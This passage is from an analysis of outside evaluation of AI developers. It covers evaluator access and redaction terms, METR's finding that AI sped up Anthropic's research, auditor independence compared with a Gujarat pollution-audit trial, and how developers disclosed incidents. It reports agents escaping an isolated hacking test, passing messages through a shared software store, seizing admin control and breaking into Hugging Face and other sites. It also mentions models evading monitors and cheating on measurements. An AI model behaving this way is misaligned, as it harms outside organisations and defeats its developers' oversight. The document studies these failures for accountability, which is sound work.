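| Subject | Weaknesses in the monitoring of OpenAI's agents | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Four claims about whether models work against their developers |
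| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Internal data, results from unreleased models, about 15 interviews | Agreed models and training records; staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| What the public gets | A broad summary of a 61-page report | A redacted version of a report of about 100 pages | Two reports |
| What the company can take out | Sensitive information | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
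| Can the evaluator disclose redactions? | Not independently | Yes, and whether its findings depended on them | Yes, and how they affect its conclusions |

The last row matters most to readers who have only the public report. If evaluators can disclose redactions, these readers can at least be more cautious about conclusions with missing evidence. The later arrangements are better in this respect than the summer pilot.

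Apollo's rule about unfavourable findings limits the reasons OpenAI can give for a redaction, but it can't always prevent one. Suppose Apollo found that a model had used a particular trick to evade a monitor. The details would embarrass OpenAI and also help other people defeat the monitor. OpenAI could honestly ask Apollo to remove them for security, and outsiders couldn't tell how much the embarrassment had influenced the request.

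The agreement is stricter about conversations. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the information is correct. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

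Such a rule makes sense because employees can be mistaken and a casual remark is poor evidence. The right to report a refusal also gives OpenAI a reason to cooperate, much like the adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues recommend. But readers would learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, not whether it was a monitor that had been off for a week or a minor disagreement about dates.

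Another restriction could stop the engineer from speaking at all. When employees who aren't on the approved list contact the evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, WXPR reports. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but neither route helps much if the employee doesn't want the company to know.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

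The most detailed result from this kind of access concerns how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the company's research. If it was, dangerous new capabilities might arrive faster than people could prepare for them. Researchers particularly worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.

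Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes much of METR's report of 5 November. METR said that Anthropic had given it unprecedented access to internal data, including test results for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, and figures on computing power, headcount, staff code output and spending on AI agents. METR interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide but predefined set of subjects that excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR also collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback, so the evaluators depended on the company for skilled help as well as access.

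METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence that progress has accelerated is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The whole interval is above 1, so the index is good evidence of acceleration, though the size of the change is much less certain. METR's own range is wider, which makes sense because the interval covers only uncertainty in the trend, not the possibility that the index measures progress poorly.

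METR lists several ways its estimate could be wrong. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it could overstate improvement in messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But METR could have underestimated the acceleration if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

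Outsiders couldn't have found this acceleration as easily from released models. Mowshowitz says someone looking only at those could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress hadn't changed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. That is a strong argument for letting evaluators see unreleased models, but it also means the estimate depends considerably on a few recent results that the public can't examine.

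METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate, again highly uncertain, that AI use accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Staff told METR that, for now, AI mostly helps human researchers and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions.

The staff's estimates were far higher. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. An outsider who simply repeated the employees' answers would have given the public a number about six times too high.

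According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected the result to show a substantial acceleration. This makes the finding a little more credible, because evaluators who reach a conclusion they didn't expect are less likely to have been looking for confirmation.

### Comparison with Anthropic's own figures

By then, Anthropic had published several estimates of its own. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed. It gave a figure of at least 1.5 in September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and a figure of 1.7 in the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR explained that its own figure was higher because it had included newer, unreleased models.

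METR's estimate of a doubling does not prove Anthropic's August statement wrong, because METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its earlier pace, while Anthropic compared its current pace with what it would be without AI. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be making the company about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), which is less than double. On METR's central estimates, Anthropic's statement would have been true even in October.

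METR also reviewed the public and private versions of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers of the public version could not have reached this conclusion on their own. The September figure of "at least 1.5" is consistent with METR's estimate, but only because "at least" allows for higher figures.

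The definitions matter because Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, read both documents and thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed that threshold. If she is right, METR's finding should affect what the company is committed to doing, as well as what outsiders believe about it.

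### The redactions and Anthropic's defence of them

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

This particularly affects METR's predictions. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, so other researchers can't check whether METR has missed one.

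Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post on the day the report appeared. In the post, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he admitted that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision and said the company was still weighing the advantages and disadvantages.

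The argument is stronger here than for most subjects, because a full explanation of why one company is speeding up could help another do the same. But the redactions METR accepted as reasonable in 2025 were small, whereas the material missing from the November report is central to its conclusions.

Redactions limit how much the public can learn from a report. Suppose, as an invented example, that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. Readers who can't see the evidence have only METR's word, so for them the report has a likelihood ratio of 4, even if METR saw overwhelming proof. If a second, equally reliable team examined the same evidence, reasoned independently and reached the same conclusion, the ratio would rise to 16.

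That second team could be officials or another evaluator, who could read the full report in confidence without giving competitors the details. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he thinks legislators should want to see the full report. Most people would still have to take somebody's word for what it says, but they would no longer be relying on only one organisation.

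It is also unclear how much Anthropic risked by allowing publication. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may well welcome the finding that its models are improving twice as fast. The same finding is alarming for safety and was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. METR's criticism of the August report is better evidence of openness, because it is hard to see how Anthropic could gain from readers learning that it had understated the acceleration.

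McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including its position on the Responsible Scaling Policy and new safety and security measures. That analysis could add a lot if Anthropic released evidence that METR had to leave out, or said plainly whether it had crossed the threshold Cotra mentioned. Outsiders would learn little new if Anthropic only repeated that AI was speeding up research by an uncertain amount.

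He also said that METR's assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised in September, and that METR's work had begun well before that promise. The November report therefore doesn't fulfill the promise, although it does show that Anthropic can give outsiders unusually deep access.

### Publishing the evidence or testing a claim

METR and Apollo approach the problem of confidential evidence differently. METR asks a broad question, such as how much AI is speeding up a company, and would like outsiders to see enough of the evidence to form their own view. This works best for questions on which experts disagree, because a reader who thinks METR has misunderstood the effect of computing power, for example, can redo that part of the analysis and keep the rest. This advantage mostly disappears when a company removes the evidence.

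Apollo's pilot at OpenAI starts instead from four specific claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- People would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Readers can learn from a verdict on a claim like this even if they see little of the evidence. One well-documented attempt at subversion in the company's records would disprove the claim about internal use. The claim about tests is vaguer, because it depends on what counts as a "strong" test, and a developer could always object that a failed test was unrealistic.

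Testing stated claims is limited because the company and the evaluator have to agree on the claims beforehand. A model that never subverted its developers might still be dangerous because it was careless or easy for criminals to misuse, and Apollo's four claims would not cover these dangers. Apollo plans to publish the questions it could not assess, which should help readers notice some of the gaps. METR's new assignment at OpenAI is more open-ended.

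The approaches could work well together. An open-ended investigation can find the problems people should ask about, and the developer can then make a precise claim about each one for someone else to test.

### One company's results and the others

The finding of roughly doubled progress applies to Anthropic. Another developer might have different models, computing power and ways of using AI, so its research may not have accelerated by the same amount. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as saying that it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher, but that is the company's own description. After its November agreements, OpenAI also released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time. Mowshowitz considered this an excellent sign. Such data can help outsiders follow a company's progress, though it doesn't show how much of that progress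 AI has caused.

Some findings are easier to generalise than others. If evaluators find that employees at a respected company greatly overestimate how much AI helps them, it makes sense to distrust similar surveys elsewhere until someone has tested them. Weaknesses in one company's monitoring also give other companies a reason to check their own for the same problems. METR's researchers found new weaknesses in monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

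Comparing companies fairly requires asking them all the same questions at about the same time. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk of agents misbehaving inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had made no further redactions that were important to its conclusions. The public therefore got a clearer account of what was missing than it did from the OpenAI pilot that summer.

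Without a shared exercise of that sort, a company that lets evaluators in can look worse than rivals that stay silent, the same drawback that Avin and colleagues describe for publishing failures. Readers of METR's reviews know about a faulty experiment at Anthropic, a survey that proved little and a public report that understated the acceleration, but they have no comparable information about a developer that has never allowed such a review.

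## Experiments on auditing: who pays the auditor, and whether audits change trust

Readers of a redacted evaluation have to take the evaluator's word for much of it, so it matters what the evaluator would lose by reporting bad news. In many industries, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Economists ran an experiment in India to test how this affects audit reports, and what happens when someone else chooses and pays.

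### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the regulator.

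The system required auditors to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

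The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a different system for the 2009 and 2010 audits.

| | Ordinary system (240 plants) | Changed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund raised for the study |
| Fee | Whatever the two agreed | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
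| Re-checks | None that the auditors knew about | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the readings matched the re-checks |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants in the ordinary system without warning the auditors. In that system, 29% of audit reports falsely put a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably looked less suspicious than very low ones. Under the changed system, the rate of false reports was about 6%, which is 23 percentage points lower.

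Some audit firms worked under both systems, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. They found that the same firms reported more truthfully under the changed system, which means the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. A firm's honesty depended heavily on who had hired it, which is a reason not to rely too much on an auditor's reputation.

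Plants under the changed system also polluted less. When the researchers took their own measurements about six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst violations.

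The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with re-checks. If pay rose without re-checks, auditors could take the extra money and keep inventing readings. The higher fee is unlikely to explain the result by itself, since doing the work properly cost auditors about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

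The changes also didn't get more plants to take part. About three in ten filed no audit report in a given year under either system.

### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluator that hopes a developer will invite it back also has a reason to be lenient, whether or not the developer pays it. The pressure may even be stronger than it was in Gujarat. An audit team there could take up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost one client lost about 7% of its work. An evaluator that specialises in unreleased frontier models has only a handful of companies to work with, and could lose a large part of its research if one of them didn't invite it back.

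The re-checks carry over to AI much less well, because the risk of losing control of an AI system has no agreed measure, as pollution does. Two teams can sample the same pipe, test the samples by the same method and compare the results with a legal limit. If they disagree by a wide margin, somebody has probably made a mistake or lied. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating, and this was one team using one set of results. If a second team reached a different conclusion about the overall risk, nobody could tell from the disagreement alone which team was biased.

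Paying evaluators for accuracy could therefore backfire. Because there is no true value to check their findings against, the bonus would have to reward agreement with other evaluators, and a team that was alone in noticing a real danger would lose money for reporting it.

But a second team can check some results of an AI evaluation, such as how often a model refused a fixed set of requests or how many times an agent attacked a target outside its instructions. The lesson from Gujarat applies best to these. If an evaluator skews ten such results, and each has an independent 20% chance of being re-checked, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be. The developer would have to keep the same version of the model available with the same settings, which a contract could reasonably require.

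Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the trial. NPR quotes Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom campaigns for independent verification, as saying that the field of AI evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Far fewer can test for any particular danger, and fewer still are secure enough to handle an unreleased model.

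The trial's 29% also can't be used to estimate how often AI evaluators get things wrong. Many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have skipped the measurements altogether, and I know of no reason to assume that AI evaluators do the same.

Bias in an AI evaluation would more likely affect which tests the evaluator runs and how it words its conclusions, and re-checking the readings would miss both.

### What today's evaluators live on

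*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at ICML, traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them, and found that developers ran 68% of them internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provided much of the funding. The study covers only the relationships that evaluators and funders disclose.

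Transluce and METR both rely mainly on donations but have different rules about whose money they accept. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees provided 32% of its 2025 revenue and OpenAI employees 6%, all as unconditional donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves and, as of November 2026, had never done a paid evaluation, although its policy allows one if it discloses the payment.

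These donors can't dictate what Transluce writes, because its policy rules out funding that gives a funder editorial control. But the money came from the employees' personal holdings, and if those include shares in their employer, a report that badly damaged Anthropic could leave some of Transluce's supporters with less to give. The published figures may also understate the connection, because Transluce counts someone as a "developer employee" only if they worked for a developer when they donated. A gift from someone who had left the month before, with all their shares, would not appear in the 38%.

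METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it does get free access to the companies' models, which it uses for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that this access and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to keep relations "cordial". Some staff on the project the disclosure covered had close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and METR shared a research centre with some of those companies' employees.

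Refusing developers' money removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but relying on them for access can create a similar one. A developer can still decline to show METR its next model.

Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more ordinary commercial conflict. In mid-September Anthropic announced that Accenture would provide embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Accenture already had an arrangement with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt its AI tools, and an unfavourable evaluation could make those tools harder to sell. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict. Duflo and colleagues note that US law restricts the other services financial auditors can provide to companies they audit because of this kind of problem.

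### The evaluators' own rules

On 18 September more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to frontier AI companies. The forum is an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as the heads of several organisations that would get more work if companies agreed.

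The letter sets five conditions:

- Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, with full editorial control. No frontier AI company should own or govern them, give them other significant business, or pay them according to what they find.
- Companies should bring in several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, with only narrow and temporary redactions.
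- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that would survive them.
- Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do similar work.

The first condition allows a company to pay for an evaluation if the payment doesn't depend on the result. It would exclude Accenture if Accenture's other business with Anthropic counts as "significant", a term the letter doesn't define. The condition on retaliation comes closer to the Gujarat reforms, since evaluators can be sure an unflattering report won't put them out of business only if the company can't cut off their income. But the letter still lets the company choose its evaluator.

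The forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which evaluators can adopt voluntarily. It requires them to publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest, to disclose conflicts relevant to each evaluation, and to confirm that the developer did not control them. A checklist covers these points and the conditions of the test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, used it to disclose that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra, but that it got four. NPR reports that, under AEF-1, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Readers could use the disclosure to judge how much confidence to put in the result, though it didn't get SecureBio more time.

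### Bak-Coleman's objections

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the forum's members are too closely tied to the industry for the public to regard them as independent. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if evaluators of BP and Shell depended on a similar network of charities.

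The evaluators' disclosures support much of Bak-Coleman's description. Transluce publishes its donations from AI company employees, and METR lists pooled philanthropic funds, including Longview Philanthropy's, among its supporters. The researchers in Gujarat could compare the auditors' readings with a second set, but Bak-Coleman has no equivalent data to test whether these ties have changed anyone's conclusions. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports are some evidence against the idea that evaluators simply protect developers, though they can't show what a team without any ties would have written. Bak-Coleman says his point is about the structure and how it looks, as well as actual influence.

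People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and published a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), about what he considers its loopholes.

Bak-Coleman's best objection is that the checklist covers only current employment. Its question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so someone who left the developer last week, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about earlier ties too, and one that he cites asks about the previous four years. He found in METR's own disclosures that one evaluator on its November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. METR had therefore told readers about the discussions even though the question didn't require it. By his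 account, METR's checklist for an earlier report on several companies did not mention that a contributor had recently left OpenAI.

AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts "relevant to the evaluation", which surely include a pending job offer. The loophole is therefore smaller than it appears from the checklist, but the evaluator still decides what is relevant. It would be easy to add a specific question about the past few years and any current job talks.

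His second objection is that AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. The wording he quotes supports him, although AEF-1 does require evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding. His example is Goodfire, which works with OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. He accepts that the public record doesn't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor's influence would also tend to bias an evaluator against the developer, so a favourable report on OpenAI should be more convincing if a rival had money in the evaluator, and an unfavourable one less convincing. The open letter is stricter and rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company.

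Bak-Coleman also thinks the standard is too lenient about family and friends, since none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal shares that an evaluator had given to a sister. The general requirement might again cover this, and METR's disclosure of close personal relationships shows that evaluators can report more than the minimum. However, the public can't check whether others do.

His argument about future access is harder to answer with better wording. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its report, even if it discloses that wish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

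The Gujarat trial somewhat supports this view. The ordinary system failed even though it had certification, limits on repeat work and a threat of removal for false reports, while the changes that worked took decisions away from the audited plants. AEF-1 relies mainly on disclosure, which the trial did not test, so it might still work better than the ordinary system's rules did.

Avoiding all personal ties would be difficult and could make evaluations worse. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, and that experts will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. Anka Reuel of Stanford suggests in the same NPR report that academics and government staff could do more of the work. However, some of them will also have former colleagues at AI companies.

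### Four ways to pay for an evaluation

If the developer pays, the companies that create the risk bear the cost, and the money can grow with the industry. But this arrangement failed in Gujarat. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could come to depend on regular contracts from one company. Research on credit ratings gives another reason for concern. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

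An evaluator funded by donors doesn't have to please a customer. But donors may have their own interests, including shares in AI companies. A donor who fears AI might also prefer to support evaluators who find alarming results, so the bias wouldn't always favour the developer. A few donors provide much of the money, so several apparently separate evaluators could depend on the same people.

A pooled levy would be closest to the changed system in Gujarat. Every large developer would pay a fixed amount into a fund, and an outside body would choose and pay the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. If developers controlled such a body's board, they could choose lenient evaluators collectively instead of one at a time. The trial didn't test how companies would react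 to a levy, because the researchers had raised the money for its central fund. Gujarat's industry had gone to court to get rid of the audit requirement even under the ordinary system.

Governments can pay for audits without needing the developer's business, and they can pass laws that compel access. But they also have interests of their own, such as attracting AI companies or avoiding embarrassment. As a small example, METR lists AISI among its supporters, and AISI said it intended to have METR review the hacking exercise in which agents went after real targets. METR would be assessing an organisation that has given it money, though it may well do so fairly.

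Who pays the evaluator probably matters less than whether the developer can replace it. A developer could pay into a fund and still avoid scrutiny if it could pick its evaluator from a list. If one of five qualified evaluators is lenient, a developer that chooses for itself can get the lenient one every time, while a random draw gives it a one-in-five chance. An outside body could check each evaluator's skills and security, then draw at random from those that pass. The developer could object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as a link to a competitor, and someone else would decide whether the reason was good enough.

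### The presence of an audit and its quality

All the plants in Gujarat were supposed to be audited, so the trial compared better audits with worse ones. The regulator had given the ordinary reports little more than a formal review because it thought they were inaccurate. The plants under the changed system cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to get reliable reports about them.

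The trial did not measure public trust, so it doesn't show how the public would respond to audits of AI companies. Most people would see only a phrase such as "independently audited". In a conflict-of-interest policy that Bak-Coleman quotes, METR asks its staff whether full details of a conflict would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". Both he and METR are predicting how other people would react, and a survey could test that.

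Such a survey would have to compare audits of different quality, as well as companies with and without an audit. It could randomly tell each person that a company had no outside audit, that it had paid for a three-day test and approved the report, or that an evaluator it didn't choose had spent a month inside and published freely. If both kinds of audit raised trust by the same amount, people would be responding only to the presence of an audit. If answers on a 100-point trust scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. With a smaller sample, they could easily miss the difference and wrongly conclude that people don't care about an audit's quality.

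If people responded only to whether an audit took place, a careless developer could buy the most lenient one available, and regulators and insurers would have to examine each audit's terms on the public's behalf.

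## Incident records: how developers publish their failures

A developer knows when an audit is coming and can prepare for it, but it has much less control over when one of its models breaks into somebody else's computers. The way it reports such a failure is therefore a different kind of evidence from an audit. OpenAI and Anthropic both had failures like this in 2026, and the public sometimes heard about them first from someone other than the developer.

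### What a useful report contains

In an incident report, a developer should explain what the system did, what caused it, how people found out, who was harmed and what the developer has changed. It should also say what is still unknown, because readers need that to judge the rest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does most of this in a few paragraphs. On 16 July the company, which runs the model-sharing site, announced that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. It explained how they got in, what they took and what it had repaired. It also said it didn't know which model had powered the agents and was still checking whether they had reached customers' data.

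A system card covers weaknesses known at release, so it usually describes tendencies, such as using the internet without permission, rather than particular events. Outsiders also find flaws, sometimes during official testing and sometimes by accident.

One episode shows why a system card can't replace an incident report. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the edit history and, according to Fortune (2026), saw signs that OpenAI staff had probably noticed the agents and shut them down.

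OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had already reported similar behaviour, including in its material on GPT-5.6, and had considered the wiki episode another instance. Reporting by type of behaviour is a reasonable way to decide what researchers need to know about a model. But it doesn't help the wiki's owner, and readers of a general warning can't tell whether it refers to one stray post or 17,000.

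Publishing a failure can also benefit the developer, since a story about a model too capable to control may attract customers and investors as well as critics. In July OpenAI described how an internal model had misbehaved badly enough for the company to take it offline. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI kept the account of the incident off its official account because it worried that people would see it as self-promotion.

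### The incidents and the delays

The table gives Australian dates for the Medicare case. A dash means unknown.

| Incident | Developer knew | Affected party told | Public told | Who told the public first | Who checked the account | Days from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | — | — | 4 September | Outside researchers | The researchers, using the wiki's edit history | — |
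| Six cases of misbehaviour in OpenAI's training and tests, the oldest from October 2025 | — | — | 16 September | OpenAI | — | At least 320 for the oldest |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, in tests going back to April | By 30 July | — | 30 July | Anthropic | — | 91 to 120 for the earliest test |
| OpenAI agent enters a Medicare statistics website, 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian government | Australian agencies | 97 |
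| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 9–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, though it had already detected the attack | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face | METR and Redwood Research (the agents' behaviour); CrowdStrike (key findings) | 7 for the attack; 12 for OpenAI's role |

CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* mentions Anthropic's three breaches. Anadolu Agency reported in July that these breaches happened during misconfigured tests, and Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth.

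The total time between a failure and its disclosure can hide very different kinds of conduct. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency concerned. The public heard 14 days after that. The first delay is mainly a failure of monitoring. The second is the best evidence of whether OpenAI could be trusted to report bad news, because it already knew about the breach and the people affected did not.

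OpenAI looks much faster in the Hugging Face case, which took 11 days to detect and one more to announce, although it is hard to establish when a company knew about an incident.

### When OpenAI knew about Hugging Face

The attack started with a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents got out, found login details that other people had left exposed online, and used them to get into Hugging Face.

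A technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August lists several earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents using a shared software store as a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and the message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. The responders took it offline, closed the holes they had found, and restarted hacking tests two days later. The agents found another way out the next day.

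OpenAI's one-day delay in disclosure is counted from 20 July, when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. The public waited 56 days if the count starts on 26 May, when staff first saw agents getting online, and both figures are correct. The people on call in June knew about the message board, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp its significance even in July. A company where warnings are slow to reach leaders can seem to disclose quickly if outsiders start counting when those leaders find out. OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

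OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried that the attack might have affected its own data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so, which Willison (2026) calls his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

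OpenAI was right to announce its responsibility the next day, but Hugging Face would probably have named it soon anyway. If 95% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones would admit responsibility in that position, the admission has a likelihood ratio of less than 1.1. The company's later publications are better evidence of care, because it had far more choice about them.

The first announcement was incomplete. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) describes an update in late July that added other affected organisations and services. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such changes aren't a failure of reporting if they are dated, because readers can then see what the company knew and when. OpenAI dated its updates. If the public punished every correction, companies would have a reason to wait until they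 were certain, as OpenAI did over Medicare.

### Three accounts of one attack

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline in late July. OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as METR's outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with one from Redwood.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
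|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 to 13 July | May to late July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Main evidence | Its own records of about 17,600 actions | Its internal systems and staff | About 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Most useful for | What the attackers did, to the minute | Missed warnings, damage to OpenAI's own systems, the response and planned repairs | Why the agents joined in and how they worked together |
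| Main gaps | What happened inside OpenAI | The instructions given to the agents; examples of their messages | Earlier incidents, later damage at OpenAI, and whether its safeguards and response were adequate |

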